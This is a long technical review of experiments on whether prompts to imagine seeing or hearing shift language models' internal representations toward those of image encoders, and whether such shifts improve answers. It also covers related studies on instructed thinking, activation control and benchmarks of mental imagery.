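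Wang and colleagues got more evidence by repeating the experiment with ten verbs in the prompt: conceptualize, consider, describe, detail, explain, formulate, imagine, think about, wonder and write. The overall pattern held, with small differences between verbs, and "describe" could produce better agreement than "imagine".

The advantage of "describe" over "imagine" makes more sense if the text the model writes matters, since a request for a description probably leads the model to start describing the scene sooner. If the gain depended on a special state induced by the word "imagine", we would expect "imagine" to do best. This result doesn't rule out an effect on the internal state, because the prompts still contained the words for seeing and hearing.

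Changing the grammar had a much larger effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a statement of the form "they imagined seeing...", agreement was much lower. The statement contains nearly the same sensory words, so having those words in the context isn't enough. The researchers conclude that the model is following a command rather than responding to the meaning of the word. The grammar probably matters because a command to imagine a scene leads the model to describe it, while a statement about what some unnamed people imagined can be continued in many ways. A supporter of the state explanation could reply that the relevant state arises only when the model follows an instruction.

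They also replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence from a caption in the DCI collection. They plot these scores beside those for the verbs but draw no separate conclusion from them. This control tests whether any extra text in front of a caption would have the same effect. It can't isolate the effect of the sensory cue, because it removes the rest of the instruction too. The DCI sentences also describe pictures, so they add visual words about the wrong scene, much like the random attributes.

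The cue has an effect at every layer of the network, but this doesn't distinguish between the three explanations either, because the words of the reply could produce that effect even if the cue had no direct effect.

### Generated tokens and prompt tokens

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) returned to the question of where the gain arises. They compared hidden states from the prompt with those from the reply, mainly in Qwen3-14B. For the captions, they used the SEE cue throughout and took hidden states from the last layer only. They measured agreement with DINOv2 using a corrected form of CKA that leaves out each item's similarity to itself and adjusts the averages to match. With this correction, two unrelated models score near zero even when their hidden states have many dimensions.

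The average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, and the average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184. The difference is smaller in a retrieval test with ten neighbours per caption, where the generated tokens shared 12.1% of the image encoder's neighbours and the prompt tokens shared 7.8%.

Averaging in the cue's own words, which are the same for every caption, could explain part of the earlier single-pass result, but it can't explain the gap here. The last tokens of the prompt come after the whole caption, so their hidden states can reflect all of it without averaging, yet they scored only about as well as the average over the prompt. The best single position in the reply scored 0.291.

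Averaging might also have inflated the score for the reply, since the average of 128 noisy lists is less noisy than any one of them. To check, Wang and colleagues shuffled the pictures so that each caption had the wrong one. Averaging then no longer helped, so its benefit depends on the captions matching the pictures. Noise reduction may still contribute to that benefit by making a real signal easier to detect.

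Other results from the study favour the detail explanation. When the model wrote three replies to the same caption with different random choices, a mixture of their representations agreed better with DINOv2 than any single one did. The improvement was largest when the three replies came from captions of different parts of the same picture. Replies about a boat, a dock and a truck each contain something the others lack, so we would expect the mixture to describe the whole picture better. If the cue instead switched on a special internal state, we would have no particular reason to expect this improvement.

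One control tested the role of vocabulary by shuffling the tokens of each reply, having the model read the shuffled text, and measuring agreement again. Agreement fell but stayed above chance. The shuffled text contains the same words but doesn't describe a scene, so vocabulary accounts for some of the agreement. However, agreement can be above chance and still be weak, and the drop shows that word order matters too.

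The error bars in the main experiment didn't cover how much a score would change if the model wrote new replies. The study also measured this variation. Over five sets of replies, the standard deviation of a score averaged 0.0048 and never exceeded 0.0096. With about a thousand captions, chance differences in wording hardly affect the score, at least for this model and cue.

### A phrase that adds no detail

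Wang and colleagues computed agreement separately for each position in the reply and found that it rose and fell in a regular pattern. The replies began with a generic opening and a restatement of the prompt, followed by a recall phase and then a description of the scene. Some of the sharpest changes came at stock phrases such as "Okay, the user wants" and "Let me recall what I know", which contain no information about any caption.

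To test the second phrase, "Let me recall what I know", they turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, so that its replies began with the scene. They then inserted the phrase at the start of each reply. Agreement rose sharply at the inserted words, before any mention of the scene.

This is the clearest evidence for the state explanation. The phrase is the same for all 1,024 captions, so its words can't distinguish a beetle from a power station. Any difference between the hidden states at those positions must come from the caption, which is still in context, and from what the model has learned about the caption's subject. The hidden states therefore contain more information about the scene than the text the model has written so far.

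The hidden states may contain no more than the text the model is about to write, though. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token, and after "Let me recall what I know" the next words will probably concern the subject of the caption. The spike could reflect the model preparing to name that subject. This would still be a change in the internal state, but a much more ordinary one than re-creating a scene.

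Some indirect evidence supports this reading. Agreement for generated tokens was highest in the later layers, which are closest to the output, while agreement for prompt tokens was highest in the middle layers. Inserting other stock phrases would also help test whether recall causes the spike. If "Here is the answer" produced the same spike, recall would explain little of it. The insertion experiment varied the phrase but not the cue, so repeating it with HEAR would show whether the spike depends on the sense the prompt names.

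### When one model reads another's text

If the gain comes from the words the model writes, a second model should also show it when reading them. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B and OLMo3-7B-Think, a smaller open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model wrote replies to the captions, then processed both its own replies and the other model's.

OLMo3's hidden states agreed better with DINOv2 when it processed Qwen3's replies than when it processed its own. This favours the detail explanation, because OLMo3 had access only to the words of Qwen3's replies, not to Qwen3's internal state when it wrote them. Qwen3's replies may have scored better because their details were more accurate. For a caption describing Poolbeg generating station after its closure, Qwen3 correctly placed the station in Dublin, while OLMo3 placed it near Toronto.

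The opposite swap, in which Qwen3 processed OLMo3's replies, worked less well. Agreement improved at first but declined as the average included more tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later tokens conflict with what Qwen3 has learned. A simpler explanation is that a description of the wrong power station is a poor description of the picture for either model. That can't fully explain the decline, because OLMo3's own hidden states did benefit from averaging over the same flawed replies. OLMo3 might have had more to gain from even a poor description, or it might process its own mistakes more consistently than Qwen3 does.

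The regular pattern of phases disappeared when either model read the other's text. Wang and colleagues infer that the phases depend on how a model processes its own words, which supports the state explanation. The pattern barely changed between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but it changed considerably when gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, read Qwen3's text.

Shared training may explain why the two Qwen3 models agree. They also share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, while the other models use different ones. The phases come from averaging over a thousand replies at each token position, so a different tokeniser could blur them. It probably wouldn't erase them, because ordinary English words tend to be single tokens in all these models. Lining up the replies by word instead of by token would remove this doubt.

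In the swap, how well a reply agrees with the image encoder depends heavily on the text, but how that agreement rises and falls along the reply depends on the model processing it. The swap partly explains why replies agree with the encoder better than captions do. It doesn't directly explain why SEE replies agree better than HEAR replies, because every reply used in the swap came from a SEE prompt.

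### Cues as pointers to training sources

A few words at the start of a text can change much of what follows. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that had not been instruction-tuned. They supplied the first words of a model's answer to a mathematics problem and let the model continue. When the answer began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 42% to 78%.

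The word "Okay" has no mathematical content, but it opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions written by other models) in a late stage of Olmo's training. To see whether the hidden states reflected this, Wang and colleagues collected 48,496 hidden states from eight types of training documents. For each hidden state sampled from an answer, they found the ten most similar ones in this collection and counted how many came from each document type.

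Opening with "Okay" moved the answers toward reasoning traces, "To" toward explanatory mathematics, and "Answer" toward short questions with answers. These shares measure only similarity, so they don't identify which documents caused the model's behavior.

To test whether the opening word had a causal effect, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the training text, so that the traces began with "Chicken", and repeated that stage of training. When an answer opened with "Chicken", 79% of its neighbours were then reasoning traces, up from 36% with the original text, and accuracy rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. The model still treated a chicken as a bird or a food in ordinary sentences.

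Replacing a word everywhere gives the new word all the old one's uses, which helps explain this result. A more informative edit replaced "Question:" with "Okay" in a set of short questions and answers. After that, opening with "Okay" led the model to write an unrelated question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. The effect of "Okay" therefore depended on the kind of text it had introduced in training.

The same may be true of longer instructions. When "duck duck goose" replaced "step by step" in the training text, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" (about 17% accuracy) worked about as well as "Think step by step" (about 15%).

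A sensory cue could work in the same way. "What it would look like" often introduces a description, so it could make the model continue in the style of travel writing, field guides or product listings. "What it would sound like" would lead to a different and probably smaller body of text. This would explain how a cue selects a vocabulary without the model re-creating a scene. It would also explain why "they imagined seeing" works badly, since that phrase belongs to narrative and does not reliably introduce a detailed description.

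The connection is still speculative. The experiments used mathematics and, to a lesser extent, harmful requests, with no sensory cues. As in the SEE and HEAR experiment, different text also followed each opening, so the shift in hidden states combines the opening's direct effect with the effect of the words it led to.

Some measurements suggest that the words after a cue matter. In mathematics answers that contained a paragraph starting with "Okay", the share of neighbours from reasoning traces was 100% at that word and still 77% after 255 tokens. In web text, the share fell from 79% at the word to 5% within eight tokens. Inserting "Okay" late in an answer also produced only a brief shift, and accuracy was lower than without the insertion. A cue can therefore shift the hidden states immediately, but the shift doesn't last unless the surrounding text supports it. If sensory cues behave similarly,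 their direct effect could be largest at the start of a reply and contribute little to an average over 128 tokens.

### Holding the text fixed

To separate the two routes, an experimenter could keep the caption *c* and the reply *y* the same and change only the prompt *p*. The experimenter would paste the same reply after a SEE prompt and after a HEAR prompt, have the model read each version, and average the hidden states over the reply's tokens alone.

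Let *S*(*p*, *q*) be the agreement with DINOv2 when cue *p* precedes a reply that the model wrote under cue *q*. The main experiment measured only the two cases in which *p* and *q* match. The table gives invented numbers for all four cases.

| | SEE reply | HEAR reply |
|---|---|---|
| SEE cue in front | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| HEAR cue in front | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The main experiment would report a gap of 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06. We can split it in two:

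*S*(SEE, SEE) − *S*(HEAR, HEAR) = [*S*(SEE, SEE) − *S*(HEAR, SEE)] + [*S*(HEAR, SEE) − *S*(HEAR, HEAR)]

In the first bracket, the cue changes and the SEE reply stays fixed, which gives 0.02. In the second, the reply changes and the HEAR cue stays fixed, which gives 0.04. If we change the reply first, the cue contributes 0.01 and the reply 0.05. When we average the two orders, the words in the reply account for 0.045 of the gap and the direct effect of the cue for 0.015.

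If the scores stayed the same when the cue changed, the words would explain the whole shift on this measure. If the scores changed with the cue and hardly depended on the reply, the state explanation would account for most of the shift. The evidence so far makes a mixed result most likely, with the larger share due to the words. Even a small direct effect of the cue would be interesting, because it would mean that the model represents the same sentence more visually when told to imagine seeing.

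When a SEE reply is placed after a HEAR prompt, its opening may contradict the prompt, because SEE replies often begin with a statement that the user wants to know what something would look like. The contradiction could disturb the hidden states and lower the score, which would look like a direct effect of the cue. Cutting the opening sentences from every reply would help avoid this. It would be better to use text that favours neither cue, such as replies to the no-cue prompt or descriptions written by people.

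A direct effect could also be trivial. Suppose the SEE cue adds the same list of numbers *b* to every caption's representation, so that each *zᵢ* becomes *zᵢ* + *b*. This would clearly separate the SEE representations from the HEAR ones along the see–hear axis, but it would add nothing about any particular caption. It could still change some cosine similarities, and therefore the neighbour overlap. CKA on the original lists of numbers would not change, because it first subtracts the averages. An effect that appears in both neighbour overlap and CKA would be better evidence that the cue changes how the model relates the captions to one another.

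The other version of the test gives the SEE and HEAR replies to an unrelated text-only model, without the cue or the caption, and again cuts the sentences that repeat the instruction. The swap between Qwen3 and OLMo3 comes close to this but lacks the HEAR replies. If the second model shows the full gap between SEE and HEAR, the words are enough to produce it. If the gap is smaller, either some of the effect may have depended on the first model's internal state, or the second model may extract less from the same text. Giving the replies to several models of different strength would help distinguish these explanations.

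This version can also separate the effect of detail from that of vocabulary. Instead of using a second language model, the experimenter could average GloVe's fixed lists of numbers for all the words in a reply, which ignores word order and context. If the average reproduced most of the gap, word choice would be enough to explain it. If the average reproduced little of the gap but a full language model recovered it, the information behind the gap would lie in how the words combine, such as which object is red and which one stands behind it.

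## Whether an instruction changes internal states that the output does not show

The sensory-cue experiments did not vary the cue while keeping the model's text fixed. Researchers have done this for other concepts by telling a model to think about one thing while it writes about another. If the hidden states then represent the first thing more strongly, the written words can't be the reason.

### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

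Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Each prompt told the model to copy a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and write nothing else. One version also told it to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while it wrote, and another told it not to think about the word.

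To find aquariums in the hidden states, Lindsey needed a list of numbers that stands for the concept. The request "Tell me about aquariums" produces a hidden state at the last token before the reply, but much of it would be the same for any request of this form. Lindsey therefore subtracted the average for 100 other words, such as "desks" and "patience". If *h*(*c*) is the hidden state for word *c* at a given layer, the concept's direction at that layer is

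*v*(*c*) = *h*(*c*) − (1/100) Σ *h*(*w*)

where *w* runs over the 100 other words. The strength of the concept in a copied token is the cosine of the angle between the token's hidden state and *v*(*c*). Lindsey averaged this strength over the sentence at each layer, and used the directions of unrelated words to find the level to expect by chance.

In every model, the concept was represented above chance under "think" and more strongly than under "don't think". In most models, it was slightly above chance even under "don't think". The gap between the two conditions appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed toward the end. Promising a reward or a punishment for thinking about the word produced a very similar gap.

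Less capable models typically had a larger gap, so the effect is not a sign of an advanced model. The newer models differed mainly in their last layer, where the hidden state determines the next token. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still above chance in that layer, as if the model were about to write the word, while in Opus 4.1 it had faded. Lindsey suggests that a capable model may predict the next word of the sentence more confidently, and that this masks other signals.

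Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, probably carry some trace of "aquariums" forward whatever the instruction. "Think about" may increase the attention given to the word, using machinery that developed for requests to talk about a topic. Lindsey took the direction from a moment when the model was about to write about aquariums, which fits this account. A strong signal may therefore partly mean that the model is ready to describe them.

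### The effect in text-only models

Claude models accept images, so these results can't show what a text-only model does. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) repeated the copying test on 25 downloadable models, several of them text-only. They used 50 sentences and ten concepts, and added a baseline prompt that didn't tell the model to think about anything.

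They measured the effect of an instruction as the change in the concept's average strength, divided by how much that strength varied between sentences without the instruction. They averaged this over the concepts and took the best layer. The table shows the results for six of the text-only models. A positive number in the last column means the instruction pushed the concept below the baseline.

| Model | Rise under "think about" | Drop under "do not think about" |
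|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.55 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.12 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.52 | −0.30 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Llama 3.1 8B also had the highest overall score for control among all 25 models, so the effect does not require training on images or a large model. When this model was told to think about a concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, the strength of the concept followed the same order almost exactly. The result for GPT-OSS is weak evidence, because picking the best layer gives a positive score even when there is no effect.

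The hidden state varies little along the direction for bread, one of the concepts, across sentences that have nothing to do with bread. Even a modest rise is therefore many times larger than the usual variation, so a rise of 14 doesn't mean that bread dominates the hidden state.

The rise was strongest on punctuation and on words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens have spare capacity, while the hidden state for a word like "crowded" is mostly used to copy the sentence correctly. In two Olmo models, control was about as strong before instruction tuning as after it, although no stage of training was designed to produce it.

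### Whether mentioning the word is enough

The baseline prompt doesn't contain the concept word, so the rise under "think about" combines the effect of the instruction with the effect of reading the word. The "do not think about" prompt also contains the word, but it left most models near the baseline. This suggests that reading the word adds little, unless the negative instruction cancels its effect.

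Other evidence suggests that simply mentioning a concept plays a larger role. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept is easiest to recover from the hidden states after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress it, and far harder when the prompt never mentions it.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Kowalski and colleagues multiplied the cosine by the length of the hidden state. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine alone stayed above the baseline in later layers under "do not think about", but the hidden states became shorter, which brought the product back down. Neighbour overlap uses cosines and ignores length, so the elevated cosine is relevant to the question about sensory cues.

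Lindsey's controls included statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", placed beside the request to copy. The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller than with instructions, or absent. Instructions therefore have an effect that statements don't. Similarly, "they imagined seeing" did not work as a sensory cue. But both versions of the statement contain the word "aquariums", so comparing them can't show how much the word contributes by itself.

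The best evidence that an instruction does more than keep words from the prompt active inside the model comes from tasks whose answer is not in the prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. They read each hidden state by estimating how much it raises the chance of the model writing any given word, now or later, averaged over a thousand ordinary texts. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top words included "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, the end of "crookedly" replaced them. The number seven appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so the model must have calculated it without writing it down.

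When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the top words included "orange", "imagine" and "imagery". The last two show that the model represented the task of imagining, which it could do without representing how an orange looks. The method can only give words that the model is inclined to write, and "imagery" is a natural word for the task in the prompt.

The same study found that mentioning a concept can activate the model's internal representation of it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Any test of a silent sensory cue therefore needs a control prompt that contains the caption without telling the model to do anything with it.

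### When the prompt doesn't name the target

An instruction to think about aquariums tells the model which subject to represent. A harder kind of test draws on neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave text-only Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 example sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. Each sentence was labelled 0 if the model's hidden states for it fell below the median along some direction, and 1 if they fell above it. The prompt then told the model to imitate one of the labels. In one version the model wrote its own sentence, and in the other the researchers supplied a random sentence as its reply.

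The directions included the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences and several principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them. The moral direction was the easiest to control, and high-ranking components were easier to control than low-ranking ones. The effect on the target was larger than the average effect on all components for components 1 to 32, but not for components 128 and 512. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effects followed the same pattern but were much smaller.

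Even those smaller effects may come from text the model was preparing to write. After 256 examples, a model told to imitate the "moral" label may plan a kind sentence, and its hidden states may reflect that plan even though the researchers replace its output with their own sentence. Lindsey raises this objection and accepts that the aquarium test has a similar weakness, although its prompt tells the model not to write about the word.

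*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the labelled examples. Models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and raise a score, without being told what the score measured. Of 120 tests, 45 showed a significant effect in the right direction, but all the effects were small (Cohen's *d* below 0.5). Half of the tests concerned the label the model gave the sentence when asked, not its hidden states. Qwen3-32B, the main model in the sensory-cue experiments, succeeded in only 6 of its 30 tests.

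Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, compared free and fixed text using 42 scores computed from the hidden states. When models could choose their own sentences, the best one moved its scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But sentences written for it by another model of similar skill could move the scores about as far, so the choice of words explains at least part of the change. With the sentence fixed, only three of ten models showed any control, and the gap between trying to raise a score and trying to lower it was at most 1.8 points. None of the three is text-only, and Qwen3-32B was among the seven that showed no control. Training on images probably doesn't explain the three models' success, since smaller models from the same families failed.

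These weak results are only limited evidence against an effect of sensory cues. A model can fail at neurofeedback because it never discovers what raises the score, whereas a cue like "imagine what it would look like to see" includes the target. The aquarium test is a closer comparison, and it found a strong effect in most models. The neurofeedback results are a better reason to expect silent effects to be small, since they suggest that what a model writes can change its hidden states about ten times as much as anything it does without writing.

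### Why a stronger concept is not a more visual one

Most of the concepts in these studies don't isolate sight or sound. Lindsey's list includes trumpets and snow, which people can see or hear, but the direction for trumpets combines their shape and sound with jazz, armies and whatever else the model associates with them. When activation along that direction increases, we can't tell which of these associations has grown.

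Even a large rise for every concept would not bring a model closer to an image encoder. Suppose a model copies the same sentence while thinking about each of a thousand captions in turn. The sentence contributes the same list *s* every time, and the instruction adds the caption's own direction with strength *a*:

*z*(*c*) = *s* + *a* · *v*(*c*)

Subtracting the average over all captions removes *s*, and *a* then only multiplies every list by the same factor. Cosine similarity does not depend on that factor, so each caption has the same neighbours whether *a* is 1 or 10. A SEE cue would have to change *v*(*c*) itself to move the geometry toward DINOv2, for example by giving more weight to a trumpet's shape and less to its association with jazz.

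There is some reason to doubt that a silent instruction can shift a model's representations toward sight or sound. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of a hidden state that a few words can capture accounts for at most 10% of its variation, and that instructions like theirs did not change the rest of the model's representation of a text. If the information that matches an image encoder lies mostly in the rest, a silent instruction may have little effect on that match.

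### A copying test with "see" and "hear"

None of these studies compared a silent cue to see with a silent cue to hear, but the copying test could easily be adapted to do so. The experimenter would give a text-only model such as Qwen3-32B a caption describing a scene and a neutral sentence to copy, perhaps "The train arrived precisely on schedule". The first version of the prompt would tell the model to imagine what it would look like to see the scene while copying the sentence. The second would change only "look" to "sound" and "see" to "hear". A third would tell the model to think about the scene, and a fourth would include the caption without any instruction about it. The experimenter would have to turn off the model's thinking mode, or it might describe the scene in its reasoning before copying the sentence.

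The copied sentence would be the same for every caption, and the experimenter would average the hidden states over its tokens alone, so the cue's own words would not enter the average as they did in the single-pass experiment. If the model ignored the captions while copying, all the representations would be nearly identical and their overlap with DINOv2 would be close to chance. The overlap will probably be above chance under all four prompts, because attention carries information from the caption into the sentence's tokens even if copying doesn't require it. The important test is whether SEE gives more overlap with DINOv2 than HEAR does, and HEAR more with BEATs than SEE does.

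The experimenter should first subtract the average over captions, for the reason given above, and report each layer separately. Instructed thinking shows up mainly in the second half of the network and often fades in the final layers, so an average over all layers could hide a small effect. Punctuation should be scored separately because the copying tests found the strongest signal there. The experiment would also need several different sentences, because a sentence's content could affect the result. For example, Lindsey's list includes "Wind chimes tinkled melodically on the porch", which might help the HEAR cue or interfere with it.

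Even if the expected difference between SEE and HEAR appeared, it might only reflect words the model was preparing to use to describe the scene. To check this, the experimenter could use the method of Gurnee and colleagues to remove from each hidden state the part that a few words can capture, then compute the overlap again. If the difference disappeared, the cue probably worked through words the model had not written. If it remained, the cue would have changed something the model can't readily put into words, which would be hard to explain as preparation for a description.

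## Whether the shift improves answers to sensory questions

A cue can move a text-only model's hidden states toward those of an image encoder without improving its answers about how things look, because later layers respond strongly to some directions in a hidden state and hardly at all to others. In the simplest case, the model's leaning toward "yes" is a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state *z*, with weights *w*. If the cue adds a change *Δ* to the hidden state, the leaning becomes

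*w* · (*z* + *Δ*) = *w* · *z* + *w* · *Δ*

When *Δ* is at right angles to *w*, the last term is zero, so the answer stays the same however much *Δ* rearranges the captions' neighbours.

Experiments that change hidden states directly have had mixed results. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes giving a model a picture and a ready-made answer naming a different object, then asking whether it had intended that answer. Even when the researchers added the named object's concept to the hidden states, the model accepted the answer in at most 1.3% of trials. But *text steers vision* reports that directions for counting and spatial relations, taken from text-only models, improved scores by 34.2% on counting tasks and 15.8% on spatial ones when added to a model that takes images. These results don't establish whether the shift under a SEE cue affects answers.

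### Questions about pictures, answered from captions

Wang and colleagues tested whether a SEE cue helps Qwen3-14B answer questions about pictures using only captions. The questions come from *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for models that take images. Each picture has one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, captioned the pictures. It was told to copy code and arithmetic line by line and to describe only what was visible in the other pictures. The researchers left out the category that tests reading text in a picture. Qwen3-14B then received each caption and question with one of two prompts. The no-cue prompt told it to answer "by using the CAPTION", and the SEE prompt told it to answer "by imagining what it looks like to see the CAPTION".

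Accuracy rose from 64.78% to 67.14% on 2,334 questions. The table converts the percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| Category | Questions | Correct, no cue | Correct, SEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film posters | 294 | 206 | 232 | +26 |
| Scenes | 400 | 283 | 289 | +6 |
| Landmarks | 400 | 214 | 219 | +5 |
| Celebrities | 340 | 171 | 176 | +5 |
| Artworks | 400 | 242 | 246 | +4 |
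| Existence of an object | 60 | 51 | 54 | +3 |
| Count | 60 | 42 | 45 | +3 |
| Position | 60 | 31 | 33 | +2 |
| Common sense | 140 | 114 | 116 | +2 |
| Code | 40 | 38 | 39 | +1 |
| Colour | 60 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 40 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Translation | 40 | 39 | 37 | −2 |
| **All** | **2,334** | **1,512** | **1,567** | **+55** |

Film posters account for 26 of the 55 extra correct answers. Without them, accuracy rises only from 64.0% to 65.4%. The categories closest to plain visual facts (existence, count, position and colour) together gained 8 correct answers out of 240, and colour gained none.

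Wang and colleagues point out that arithmetic and translation didn't improve, and conclude that the cue helps specifically where reasoning about the imagery makes the caption clearer. The results are consistent with this, but these categories have only 40 questions each, so a change of one or two answers in either is weak evidence.

### Whether the gain could be chance

Wang and colleagues call the gain significant but don't name a test. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, with *p* for the accuracy in both runs combined and *n* = 2,334,

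*z* = (0.6714 − 0.6478) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) ≈ 1.7

A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. Without the film posters, *z* drops to about 0.95.

The runs aren't independent, though, since the same model answered the same questions. A paired test such as McNemar's ignores every question whose outcome stayed the same. If *b* answers changed from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong,

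*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

We know that *b* − *c* is 55, but the reported accuracies don't give *b* + *c*. If 155 answers went from wrong to right and 100 went from right to wrong, *z* would be 3.4, which is strong evidence of a difference. The result would be significant as long as fewer than about 790 answers (a third of the total) changed. If the outcomes under the two prompts were unrelated, about 1,050 would have changed, and *z* would again be 1.7.

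Most outcomes were probably the same under both prompts, so the gain would probably be significant in a paired test. The test should treat each picture as one unit, because both questions about a picture depend on the same caption. Even then, a significant result would show only that these two prompts differ. Any rewording might move accuracy by a point or two, so we'd need to try several neutral rewordings to know whether a gain of 2.4 points is unusual.

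### A painting the model remembered

The SEE prompt also omits the instruction to use the caption. This seems to matter in the example Wang and colleagues print, where the question is whether an artwork exists as a painting. The caption describes people skating on a frozen river, horses pulling carriages, and buildings under a cloudy sky.

Without a cue, the model answers "no". Its stated reason is that the caption doesn't mention a painting and could equally describe a photograph or a drawing. With the cue, it correctly answers "yes", on the grounds that the scene resembles a well-known painting that exists, *Winter Landscape with Skaters* by Hendrick Avercamp.

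The model got the answer by recalling a painter, although Wang and colleagues present this as an example of answering correctly by visually imagining the scene. The reply adds no visual detail to the caption, and imagining skaters on a river wouldn't reveal whether someone had painted them. The cue may have helped simply because the model no longer treated the question as a check on what the caption states.

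The gain on film posters could have a similar cause. Fu and colleagues describe the poster, celebrity, scene, landmark and artwork questions as more about a model's knowledge. A model that goes beyond the caption might recognise a film from a description of its poster, which would be useful, though the improvement would be in recall.

The cue could also raise accuracy by making the model readier to answer "yes". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model gets 40% of the "yes" questions right and 95% of the "no" questions, an average of 67.5%. After a change of prompt it gets 64% and 85% right, an average of 74.5%. Psychologists separate this kind of change from a real improvement in discrimination with the measure

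*d′* = *Z*(share of "yes" questions answered "yes") − *Z*(share of "no" questions answered "yes")

where *Z* converts a share into the matching position on a normal curve. Here *d′* is about 1.39 both before and after. The model has become less cautious but no better at telling true descriptions from false ones. Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" questions would show whether this happened in the MME test.

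The most useful control would be a HEAR version of the prompt, which would also drop the instruction to use the caption. If it raised accuracy as much as SEE did, the gain would have little to do with sight.

### Sentences turned into pictures

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested the cues on a task without yes-or-no questions. They had Qwen3-32B write one sentence about each caption, describing either its "visual scene" or its "sound". Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, made a picture from each sentence. They compared each picture with the original using DreamSim, a measure trained to reflect how similar two pictures look to people. Pictures made from the SEE sentences were closer to the originals, including on the Wikipedia captions.

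The paper's example is a caption about a blue and white fishing boat in a harbour. The SEE sentence repeats the caption almost word for word, including the green pickup truck and the dock of white, green and blue concrete blocks. The HEAR sentence mentions creaking ropes, waves and seagulls but leaves out the truck and the surrounding buildings. It also describes the concrete dock as wooden.

An image generator can't draw a truck that the sentence doesn't mention, so the HEAR pictures were bound to be worse. The experiment had no condition without a cue, so the difference could come entirely from what HEAR removed. In the boat example, giving the image generator the original caption would probably have worked as well as giving it the SEE sentence. The test confirms that a cue changes which details the model writes down and that this change affects a second system that uses the text, but it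 doesn't show that SEE improves on the information the model already had.

### Letters that combine into objects

Tests of mental imagery are harder because the description doesn't contain the answer. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) adapted one from a 1989 experiment on people. The subject imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left, attaches a capital J to the bottom, and names the resulting object, which is an umbrella.

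The researchers used 12 items from the original experiment and wrote 48 new ones, which can't have been in any model's training data. One hundred people each heard 15 of the 60 items and answered without drawing. Since many figures have more than one reasonable answer, 376 other people looked at a drawing of the finished figure and rated how well it represented each answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The researchers also rated every answer, because the outside raters kept giving high ratings to literal answers such as "bd". The final score is the average of the two groups' ratings.

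| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, making an image at each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly beat the human average. McCarty and Morales count o3 as beating it too, but its *p*-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to correct for 18 comparisons.

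Longer reasoning raised GPT-5's score at every step, from 2.04 with minimal effort to 2.53, 2.97 and finally 3.35. Making images lowered o3's score and made no significant difference to the scores of the two other models that did so. The best models may therefore work out the figure in words, for instance by tracking which part is curved and which way it faces, without needing anything like a picture. Some people may not need one either, since the one participant who reported no mental imagery had the fifth-highest score of the hundred.

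The results show little about what a model can learn from text alone. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were trained on images, and none of the downloadable models reached the human average. Qwen 3 scored lowest of the models tested. Qwen 3 VL, its counterpart trained on images, scored somewhat higher, but the difference wasn't significant.

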